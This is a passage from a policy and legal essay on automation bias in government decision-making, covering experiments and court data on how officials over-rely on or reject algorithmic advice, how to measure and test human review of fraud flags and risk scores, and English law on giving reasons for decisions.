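### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

Trust is one influence on automation bias. In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people initially assumed that an automated aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they were told why the aid might make mistakes. That explanation led them to rely on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted, so knowing why a tool fails can evidently reassure people without helping them spot the failures.

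Kazim and Tomlinson's survey of the research suggests that people doing several tasks at once may rely too heavily on a system even if they do not trust it much. The same can happen with a single task if the output is complicated to check. An officer can check a £16,000 capital limit against a bank balance in a minute, but checking "high risk of fraud" may take a week of letters and phone calls. Too little work can also be a problem, because people with almost nothing to do may stop paying attention.

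Higher stakes seem to reduce automation bias, at least for omission errors, because people examine an output more closely when missing something would be serious. But this depends on whether the person notices the stakes. An officer is more likely to notice them when stopping somebody's only income than when closing an unflagged file. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* similarly reports that clinicians' automation bias seems strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

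Accurate systems make people worse at catching errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Laziness is not the only reason, since the rarer mistakes are, the more checking it takes to find one. If each check takes 20 minutes, an officer finds a mistake every 80 minutes on average when one output in four is wrong, but only every 67 hours when one in 200 is wrong.

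An example with invented numbers shows how this can undo most of the benefit of an upgrade. An old system gets 100 cases in 1,000 wrong, and officers catch 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. A new system gets only 20 wrong, but officers have come to trust it and catch just two, so 18 get through. The new system makes one-fifth as many errors, but almost as many get through because the error acceptance rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers let through) has risen from 20% to 90%.

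The new system is still slightly better for claimants, and it may be much cheaper to run. But the authority can no longer rely on its officers to catch the remaining errors.

### Advice that matches a stereotype

Findings about students and doctors may not apply to benefits officials. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published what Kazim and Tomlinson describe as the first paper on automation bias in public administration. It covers three experiments in the Netherlands between February 2020 and February 2021, with 2,854 participants in total.

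In the first experiment, participants imagined sitting on a school board and deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They read a written evaluation of each teacher and a numerical prediction of the teacher's performance. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the prediction, and half that a human expert had. The second experiment repeated this and varied the teachers' names. In the third, the participants were civil servants.

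None of the three experiments found that people followed the algorithm more than the human expert. The civil servants followed it less. The researchers attributed this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had just been in the news. The tax authorities had used nationality, among other things, to pick out high-risk applicants.

These results do not contradict the flight experiment, in which Skitka and colleagues compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with the same advice from a person, so their participants could have relied far too much on both without the experiment finding a difference. A teacher who loses a job because of a wrong prediction is harmed whether or not the board would have believed a human expert just as readily.

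The second experiment did find a different effect, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. The teacher with the lowest prediction had a traditionally Dutch name in one group and a traditionally Moroccan name in the other. Participants were significantly more likely to rely on the low prediction when the name was Moroccan, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. That could be because officials are more careful than the public, or just because these officials had recently read about a discrimination scandal.

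In another Dutch experiment, reported in *‘Just like I thought’*, police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommended where to patrol or what to do next. They were also selective, trusting and following recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust.

An officer can sensibly become more confident when a system's output matches their own view, because two independent sources that agree are better evidence than one. But if a fraud model was trained on caseworkers' past decisions, an officer may take its output as independent confirmation when it partly reflects colleagues' opinions.

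Selective adherence also makes the human reviewer a less useful safeguard than the average override rate suggests. For example, officers might override half of all wrong flags, but 80% of those on people they find sympathetic and only 20% of those on everyone else. The second group would then get little protection.

### Kentucky's bail judges

The most informative evidence about real officials comes from American courts. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version in force from March 2011. Twelve questions produced a score from 0 to 24, with seven points for a new charge while another case was pending and two for earlier misdemeanour convictions. A score of 0–5 meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14 or more high. Judges heard the category, not the score, and decided whether the defendant had to pay to get out of jail.

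About 90% of defendants were low or moderate risk, but in the months before June 2011 judges released only 32% of them without money bail. That June, the legislature introduced a recommendation against money bail for these two groups, while the scoring method stayed the same.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the economist Alex Albright compared defendants covered by the recommendation with high-risk defendants, who were not. After the law changed, lenient decisions rose by about 50% in the first group. Some of this increase may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk categories, which some had ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the categories in about 80% of cases and that, after allowing for the rest, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the line between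 moderate and high risk.

Albright also looked at people who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright argues that the recommendation changed the consequences for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the mistake is public, and a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature. The mistake of jailing a defendant unnecessarily goes unseen, because a defendant held in jail has no chance to show that release would have been safe.

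This is different from automation bias as Mosier and Skitka defined it. A judge could consider all the evidence, disagree with the recommendation and follow it anyway for protection. The same incentive may affect the benefits officer, but to the claimant's disadvantage. A manager may ask why the officer paid a flagged claim that turned out to be fraudulent, whereas an officer who suspends an honest claimant can use the flag as an excuse. Warning officers about automation bias would not change this incentive.

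Judges did not follow the recommendation equally for white and Black defendants. Albright (2024), in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the two groups had received lenient bail at similar rates before the change, but afterwards white defendants were about ten percentage points more likely to receive it.

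In Albright's 2024 analysis, most of the racial gap in the recommendation's effect arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less in general. It is unclear why they did. Once Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the new law, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. The analysis therefore gives much less support than Albright's 2019 draft to the explanation that individual judges overrode the recommendation more often when the defendant was Black. Kazim and Tomlinson report a finding of this kind from the 2019 draft. The main text of the 2025 version leaves out the racial comparison.

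An authority that looked only for prejudiced individuals could therefore miss most of a problem like Kentucky's. If benefits offices in some cities accept nearly every flag and offices elsewhere question them, claimants in different ethnic groups may fare differently even if each officer treats all claimants alike. The authority would need to compare override rates between offices as well as between officers.

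Immigration officers may respond to recommendations just as strongly. Albright cites Hausman's 2024 study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by 50% after the agency's algorithm stopped recommending release. But the algorithm's predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

### Ignoring good advice

People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, when they reject a system's advice in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that the system is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

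Aversion can hurt claimants too. If a model lists pensioners who are probably entitled to a benefit they have not claimed, an officer who distrusts computers and ignores the list leaves them without that money. None of them will complain, because they do not know about it. Judges in Kentucky who set money bail for low-risk defendants may also have distrusted the prediction, although some probably accepted it and thought even a low risk was too high to justify release.

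Kahn and colleagues tried to measure both failures. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

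The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and familiarity with AI may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. A difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability.

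Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way, which is encouraging for authorities that tell their staff how reliable a tool is. Among members of the public, this information made little difference.

The figures for aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But they counted an unchanged answer as a rejection, which seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who therefore had nothing to reject. The cadets completed 1,180 easier trials, of which about 524 should have come with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, not just those in which the advice and the first answer conflicted.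 Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

So the study does not establish that aversion is the bigger problem. It does suggest that aversion and over-reliance should be measured separately, since training that makes people less likely to accept bad advice might also make them ignore good advice. An authority that treats a rising override rate as a success could be rewarding officials for catching more errors or for rejecting more good advice.

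### Using the same tool for years

The students in the flight experiment used their aid for just over an hour, and the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. A caseworker may use the same tool every working day for five years, so nobody can simply extrapolate from these short studies to such long-term use.

Some changes over that time should reduce automation bias. Caseworkers may learn, for example, that a model often gets self-employed people's earnings wrong, and they may warn new colleagues. They also know their field better than students know a simulator, and experience gave the radiologists some protection. Other changes should increase automation bias. Caseworkers who have seen a thousand good outputs have a reason to check the next one less carefully, and they may lose practice at deciding without the tool. Kazim and Tomlinson therefore warn that the Dutch experiments may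 understate the risk among officials who are used to AI and have got over their initial scepticism.

Which changes have the stronger effect probably depends on whether caseworkers learn about their mistakes. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine will soon find out. An officer who suspends an honest claimant may hear nothing if the claimant gives up, and an officer who pays an unflagged fraudulent claim may never learn of the fraud. Five years of work without that information may make caseworkers more confident in the tool without making them any better at recognising when it is wrong.

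Experiments also use far more errors than a good tool would make. The radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms. A caseworker using a tool that is wrong 1% of the time would have to work through about 1,200 cases to see 12 errors. At 20 minutes each, that is more than 11 weeks of full-time work, which few researchers could pay for. The rare errors of a trusted system are therefore the hardest to study in a laboratory, and they are probably also the ones people are worst at catching.

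Court records avoid that difficulty. Albright's racial comparison covers 142,089 decisions that judges made in their ordinary work, with real consequences for the defendants. But court records have the selective labels problem, so they cannot show how many of the people judges kept in jail would have come to court and stayed out of trouble.

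## Designing human review and testing whether it works

Suppose a system gets 10% of its cases wrong, and an authority adds a human reviewer to catch the mistakes. The reviewer corrects 30% of the system's errors but also changes 5% of its correct outputs to wrong ones. Out of 1,000 cases, the system alone would get 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of these but introduces 45 errors among the other 900, so the authority makes 115 wrong decisions and its error rate rises from 10% to 11.5%.

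The same calculation works for any system whose outputs are either right or wrong. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers correct (the catch rate), and w the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change (the wrongful override rate). Then

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first term is the errors that get past the reviewers, and the second is the errors they add. Review makes decisions more accurate only if the total is smaller than e, which rearranges to

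c > w(1 − e) / e.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.1, or 0.45. The reviewer would have to catch more than 45% of the system's errors to fix more cases than she spoils, which means an error acceptance rate below 55%. The threshold is this high because she sees nine correct outputs, which she might spoil, for every wrong one she might fix. It rises as the system becomes more accurate. If the system were wrong in only 1% of cases, a reviewer who still changed 5% of the correct outputs would spoil more cases than she fixed, even if she caught every error.

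Reviewers can be much less accurate and still reduce errors when they check cases where errors are concentrated. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, 490 of the 670 flagged claims were honest. If every flag would otherwise stop a payment, an officer who wrongly clears 5% of the fraudulent claims only has to clear about 2% of the honest ones to correct more errors than she adds. Among the 9,330 unflagged claims, only 20 are fraudulent. If the same officer wrongly stopped even one in 400 of the honest claims there, she would add more errors than she corrected, even if she caught every fraud.

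Some cases that the AI does not flag may still be worth reviewing. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews for the main American food benefit, notes that ordinary review can find errors in unflagged cases, and that the AI cannot detect some types of error however well it performs. Reviewing unflagged cases is most useful where those types of error are common.

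The condition also gives all mistakes equal weight. If correcting an error prevents harm B and spoiling a correct output causes harm H, review is worthwhile when ecB > (1 − e)wH. In the opening example, this requires B to be more than 1.5 times H. An authority could therefore defend that review if the errors it catches would have made people homeless and the ones it adds only delay a letter.

Real reviewers can do worse than the invented one. In the lie-detection experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw predictions from a model that was right 90% of the time, but were themselves right only 76% of the time. By the formula above, they must have gone against more than 15% of the model's correct predictions, even if they corrected none of its errors. People are bad at detecting lies, so human review was unlikely to do well at this task,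 but officials who decide asylum claims or investigate fraud often have to judge whether somebody is telling the truth.

Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which people could adjust numerical recommendations. Their adjustments made the estimates slightly less accurate, although the difference was not statistically significant. They were also less likely to adjust a recommendation with a large error than one with a small error. This is the more worrying result for an authority that relies on staff to catch serious errors.

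### What Poland's override rate could not show

The number of outputs that staff have changed proves little by itself about whether review works, though authorities often cite it as proof. Poland's job centres are an example. Under a 2014 reform, software used 24 pieces of data to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30% of people were assigned to the third profile, for those with serious difficulties such as disability or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them.

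The government had intended the profile as advice, and clerks could reject it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, so the low rejection rate is weak evidence that the system was accurate. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, which would be strange if their staff had agreed with 99% of its results. Poland's audit office also found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory.

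The figure may miss some of the clerks' disagreements. Clerks had to match people's spoken answers to fixed options, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work, so they could have changed a result by recording a different answer, as an Australian aged care assessor could. The system ended for a different reason, which was that the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have laid down what data it used. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

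In the terms used above, the override rate is ec + (1 − e)w, which counts good and bad overrides together. The reviewer in the opening example changes 7.5% of outputs, made up of 3% that were wrong and 4.5% that were right. A reviewer who caught 75% of the errors and never changed a correct output would also change 7.5%, but would leave 2.5% of cases wrong instead of 11.5%.

A low override rate becomes informative once somebody has independently measured the system's errors. If 10% of the Polish profiles were wrong, clerks who changed 1% of them corrected at most one error in ten. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI that builds and tests software, compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". That is right over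 a few thousand cases, but an officer who has seen only 20 outputs may not have met an error yet.

A high rate of corrections is harder to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that this does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well as counting them. Reading ten files in which an officer rejected a flag will often show whether she found something in the evidence or just distrusted the software.

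### Planting errors and hiding outputs

To find out whether reviewers help, an authority needs cases where it already knows the answer. DWP could take closed claims whose facts investigators had established, attach wrong flags to some and right flags to others, and put them in the officers' ordinary queue. Officers should know that the department does this, but not which cases are tests. The case-handling software must prevent any decision on a test case from affecting a real payment.

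| Measure | How to get it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Error acceptance rate | Plant outputs known to be wrong and count those that reviewers let through | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Wrongful override rate | Add outputs known to be right and count those that reviewers change | The "right" answer may be an earlier official's mistake |
| Time per case | Compare the software's logs with the time a competent reviewer needs | An officer can open a file without reading it |
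| Agreement with a blind reviewer | Give the same case to an officer who has not seen the output | The blind reviewer may be the one who is wrong |

The first two rows give c and w directly, so they belong together. An authority that measured only error acceptance could get a perfect score by having officers reject every output.

The more errors an authority plants, the more precisely it can measure how many its reviewers catch. If it plants 40 and they catch 12, the measured catch rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 45%. With 400 planted errors and the same measured rate, the range narrows to about 26–35%. Planting errors also means that researchers don't have to wait months for a good system to make enough mistakes. It probably makes officers more alert too, but only while it continues, so an authority that plants errors for one month and then stops should expect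 the catch rate to fall afterwards.

Blind review suits decisions that have no known correct answer, such as whether a suspension would cause too much hardship. If officers who see the flag suspend 60% of a set of claims, and officers with the same files but no flag suspend 35%, the flag has shifted the decision in a quarter of cases. A manager can then read those files and judge whether it should have. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) uses a related approach in a field experiment on college admissions to test whether different scores for the same applicant lead to different decisions. Researchers can test this without settling whether the algorithm or the expert was right.

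Tests of human review need to use the system that the reviewers will actually work with. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested how well people could check matches from commercial face recognition software. Even untrained reviewers caught enough false matches to reduce errors significantly. But at the strictest setting, which lets through about one false match in 100,000 comparisons, their detection rate was less than half the rate at looser settings, presumably because the remaining false matches were close lookalikes. Reviewers also did much better with some algorithms than with others that were about equally accurate. A police force therefore cannot predict from a supplier's accuracy figures how well its officers will catch the errors.

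Filling in a checklist is much cheaper than testing whether human review works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts such tests with a checklist that covers, for instance, whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. An authority could tick both boxes even if its officers miss 90% of errors.

### What helps reviewers, and what only sounds helpful

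The most direct way to stop an officer relying on an output is to have her decide before she sees it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record a judgement first, and that managers track how often it differs from the system's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with designs that made people wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an authority should expect complaints from its staff.

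Deciding before seeing the system's output also uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save. This approach makes little sense for an asylum interview summary, since an official who has read 50 pages of transcript no longer needs one. It suits risk scores better, because an officer can look at bank statements in a few minutes and note whether anything seems wrong before opening the score.

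DWP goes further with advances by never telling staff that a model made the referral. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* gives this some support. It reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error when they believed an AI system had made it. The Dutch experiments on teachers' contracts found no extra deference to algorithms, so hiding the source may help only in some settings.

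Prompts reminding people to check a system's advice have a poor record. Skitka and her colleagues tried prompts, training and a second crew member in flight simulations. Among students, training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the system didn't flag), and pairs did no better than people working alone. When members of the group tested professional aircrews in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), neither the training nor the prompts had any effect. Officials shown a pop-up that reads "Have you considered all the evidence?" will probably click through it out of habit.

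Officers can hardly weigh a system's output properly if they see only a bare flag and not how uncertain the system is, but showing the uncertainty may not be enough to improve their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that a confidence score helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make the joint decisions of person and model more accurate. They suggest that people also need knowledge the model lacks, which an officer can get by phoning the claimant but not from the score alone.

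Explanations can make human review less effective. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, includes explainable decisions among its measures for effective oversight in *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

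More detail can also produce the opposite mistake, flagging correct work as wrong, at least when the reviewers are language models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), giving them a detailed record of how a system reached its answer cut the share of errors they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised false alarms on correct work from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of correct and flawed items, the extra detail is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Human officials may react differently, but the experiment is still a good reason for an authority to measure wrongful overrides whenever it redesigns the screen.

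The best explanation is probably one the officer can check. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that people choosing job candidates with an AI tool did better when the tool showed ratings on several factors instead of one combined score. For the benefits officer, "£600 from a private account on 3 March" would be more useful than "high risk", because she can ask the claimant about it and learn that a neighbour lent the money for a funeral.

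Lower caseloads ought to help, and the Polish clerks' experience suggests that they matter, but there are few good trials in public offices. Reviewing 670 flagged claims at 20 minutes each takes about 223 hours, or 32 seven-hour working days. If DWP could spare only eight days, each claim would get five minutes. It could then raise the threshold for flagging claims, which would let more fraud through but give officers time to read the remaining files. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that where there is too little time for a competent review, the machine should act alone within set limits. That is sensible for software testing, but an official may have no legal power to hand the decision to a machine.

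Training has a mixed record even with current tools. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave diagnostic advice from a language model to doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI outputs critically. Those who received only correct advice scored about 85% on diagnosis, while those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73%. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but wrong advice clearly still lowered scores by a large amount.

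The evidence suggests that the effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for and how. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The same researchers did not find this benefit with pilots. In the hiring research that BrainFacts describes, reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help either. An on-screen notice saying "you are responsible for this decision" is easy to add but probably has almost no effect. A monthly review in which a manager and an officer go through a few of the officer's files, including some in which the officer agreed with the flag, is closer to what worked with the students. But if the same manager ranks officers by cases closed per hour, they will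 reasonably conclude that they are accountable for speed.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year making freedom-of-information requests before it learned much about the tool, as it recounts in *Automating the hostile environment*. According to PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms*, caseworkers are instructed in training materials to explain why they have rejected a recommendation, but not why they have accepted one.

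This design pushes caseworkers towards agreement even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a caseworker handles 40 recommendations a day and must spend ten minutes explaining each rejection. Rejecting six would add an hour of work that she could avoid by accepting all 40. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes a similar design in Poland, where the software recorded every change of profile and clerks were expected to type in a justification.

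The Home Office could defend the rule by pointing out that reasons for rejection help developers find faults and discourage officials from overriding a recommendation out of sympathy or prejudice. The government says IPIC makes the work more efficient by guiding caseworkers on which actions to prioritise, according to Eastern Eye (2024). But an official can also *accept* a recommendation out of prejudice, and nobody will learn of it if she doesn't have to say why. Solicitors who welcomed Privacy International's complaint to the data-protection regulator say that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving reasons, and that the Home Office clearly uses the tool in decisions about people in immigration detention.

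The Home Office could easily fix this by asking caseworkers for a sentence of explanation whether they accept or override a recommendation. If that is too much for every case, the software could require a sentence for a random tenth of acceptances, without warning the caseworker. Comparing the override rate before and after the change would also show how much of the earlier agreement came from caseworkers avoiding the paperwork.

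### Green's argument against relying on oversight

If reviewers often fail, requiring human review may be worse than not requiring it. Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022), which covers 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them and let vendors and agencies escape responsibility for the harm. A department under criticism, for example, can reply that a person always decides, which shifts the debate from the algorithm to the person.

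Green would put the burden of proof on the agency before it adopts a system. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only if the system was approved. Under this scheme, DWP would have to publish something like its officers' catch rate and wrongful override rate before a fraud flag affected anyone's payment.

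The evidence against Green's first claim is stronger than it was when he wrote. In the face recognition study, ordinary people caught a useful share of errors. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which child protection staff decided which reports of possible mistreatment to investigate. Without the algorithm, staff selected reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than reports about other children. Staff who had the algorithm produced smaller disparities than staff without it, and smaller ones than the algorithm would have produced alone. The comparison with the algorithm alone is a calculation, because it never made the decisions by itself. A smaller disparity is also not the same as fewer mistakes. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that people cannot oversee algorithms.

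Green himself discusses an earlier case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave child-protection staff some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova showed in *A Case for Humans in the Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. These staff had other information about the families, which the reviewer with 30 seconds and no file lacks. Green's first claim is therefore too broad, but his remedy is still sound, because the only way to know whether a particular office resembles Allegheny or the Polish job centres is to test it.

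Johann Laux offers a more favourable view of oversight on a University of Oxford podcast (2026), in which humans are sometimes "the last line of defense" in a system for managing risk. On this view, reviewers do not have to catch most errors, because testing, monitoring and a sensible threshold should already have removed many of them. That is a good way to design a process, but the errors left for reviewers are the rarest and hardest to spot. By the arithmetic above, a careless reviewer most easily does net harm when looking for such errors.

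Another reply is that reviewers do more than catch errors. If a statute gives a decision to an official, the authority cannot remove her just because a test shows that she lowers accuracy. Suppose that officials got 18% of cases wrong before the system was introduced. The reviewed system in the opening example gets 11.5% wrong, which is worse than the system alone, at 10%, but much better than the officials alone. If the law requires a person to decide, the authority has to choose between 11.5% and 18%, so the reviewed system is the better option. If the law permits automation, the authority can also use the system alone, although claimants may then lose somebody who can consider hardship. Green's proposal is compatible with all this, provided that the agency compares the new process with real officials rather than perfect ones.

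His second stage raises more doubts. Public approval could make a flawed system look legitimate, especially if few people read the evidence. A trial before adoption also cannot show how officers will behave after three years with a tool that is nearly always right. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) offers a partial answer to the second problem in *AI and the Public Sector*, a policy paper for Open Rights Group. He would combine assessment before use with periodic audits and, for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, sunset clauses under which the approval expires. The authority would then have to produce new evidence, instead of claimants having to prove that the old evidence no longer holds.

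Few governments have gone this far. London's councils have at least begun to discuss the problem through their joint innovation body, LOTI, whose *Humans in the Loop* acknowledges Green's influence. But in the United States, keeping a human in the loop is "quickly becoming the default answer" for AI in government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

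## Giving reasons and keeping a record

An officer may weigh a fraud flag carefully, but the claimant sees only the letter that follows. Sales notes that English law places no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, so the letter must include them only if a statute or fairness in the circumstances requires it.

### When an authority must give reasons

The leading case on fairness is *Doody* (1994). Four men were serving life sentences for murder, and the Home Secretary had fixed the number of years each must spend in prison as punishment. He had taken advice from judges, which he was free to reject. The House of Lords held that he had to tell the men the gist of that advice and give reasons if he departed from it. A prisoner who knew only his crime and the number of years had almost no way to find out whether the decision had gone wrong.

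Courts do not require officials to give reasons for every decision. In *Institute of Dental Surgery* (1994), a funding council had given an institute a low rating for its research, and the High Court did not make the council explain a matter of academic judgement. This precedent is uncomfortable for discretionary decisions because it excuses officials from giving reasons where outsiders are least able to reconstruct their thinking. But the court also accepted that some interests, such as personal liberty, are so important that decisions affecting them routinely require reasons. A judge could well treat a person's only income as another such interest.

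Legislation gives some people a right to reasons. Under the Decisions and Appeals Regulations 2013, a Universal Credit claimant has a month to ask for a written statement of reasons if the decision notice did not include one. This right covers only appealable decisions, so a claimant whose payment DWP suspends probably has to rely on the duty of fairness. Australian federal law is more specific about what the statement must contain. Section 13 of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 generally lets a person who could challenge a decision demand the findings of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasons.

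Automation can obscure the fact that an official decision has been made and needs explaining. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli describes a restaurant owner who applies online for COVID support and reaches a page telling her that she does not qualify, with no reason and no way to correct her form. The example is invented but draws on real events in the Netherlands. In Amsterdam, the authority at first denied that such a response was a decision, and the applicant had to go to court to establish that it was. Once they accept that there is a decision, almost all lawyers in the countries Conticelli compares would say that the restaurant owner has a right to reasons, whether the software applies fixed rules or has learned from data.

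Reasons help a claimant decide whether a decision is worth challenging and what to argue, and they give a tribunal something to test. Writing them can also change the decision, because an officer who tries to explain why a neighbour's loan for a funeral counts as income may find that she can't justify treating it that way.

Some decisions need very little explanation. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, cites a ticket for running a red light when the offence was caught on video and an online application for a fishing licence, provided that the person can soon reach a human being. He thinks such cases are relatively rare in public administration.

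### Why courts distrust later reasons

Suppose DWP refuses a claim in June and gives one poor reason. In September, after the claimant has gone to court, an officer gives a much better one. Judges are reluctant to accept the later reason, because even an honest official may rationalise a decision in response to a challenge. Similarly, the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire that had never appeared were not lying.

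In *Ermakov* (1996), a family who had left Greece asked Westminster council for housing and said that relatives had harassed them. The council refused, and wrote that it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. After the family went to court, an officer gave evidence that he had been prepared to accept that it had happened, but thought they could reasonably have stayed where they were. The Court of Appeal would not let the council defend its decision on this new ground. It held that later evidence may clarify the original reasons but should not normally replace them.

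The rule is less strict where an authority gave no reasons at the time. In such cases, courts have been willing to consider explanations in later letters, and have sometimes refused a remedy because adequate reasons had arrived before the hearing. Sales thinks courts should in principle be more willing to do this for automated decisions, since a system that had to give reasons immediately might lose much of its speed. He still thinks judges should examine late reasons carefully, especially if the official accountable for the system cannot explain the result.

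That concession is reasonable if the later explanation rests on records made at the time of the decision. An analyst who reruns the stored data through the stored version of a model is repeating a calculation and doesn't have to remember a motive. Giving reasons late is much harder to excuse when an officer made the decision with a system's help, because the officer either had reasons at the time or did not.

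### Two letters about the same refusal

Suppose a woman applies for Universal Credit and a model flags her claim. An officer asks for her bank statements, finds £18,400 in a savings account and refuses the claim. DWP could tell her so like this:

> The system assessed you as high risk. We have therefore refused your claim.

Or it could write:

> Your savings account held £18,400 when you claimed on 3 March, and the law does not allow Universal Credit for anyone with more than £16,000 in capital. You told us that £9,000 of this belongs to your brother, but I did not accept that, because you paid your own rent from the account all year and sent us no evidence from him. A computer system picked out your claim for checking, and I gave this no weight when deciding whose money it was.

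The short letter explains at most why somebody looked at the claim. It does not justify the refusal, because no rule makes people ineligible because they are high risk. The claimant can respond only by insisting that she is honest.

Much of the value of good reasons is that they make a decision easier to challenge. With the longer letter, she knows that a statement from her brother might win the case. Without his £9,000 she would have £9,400, well under the limit. A tribunal can also see the weak point in the officer's reasoning, which is that someone can pay her rent from an account without owning all the money in it.

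DWP could make the short letter far more detailed without turning it into a justification. It could tell the woman that her score was 0.71, that the threshold was 0.67 and that she would have scored 0.58 if she had lived at her address for longer. This would explain the score well, and she would need it if DWP had recorded the wrong address, but the length of her tenancy has nothing to do with the limit on capital.

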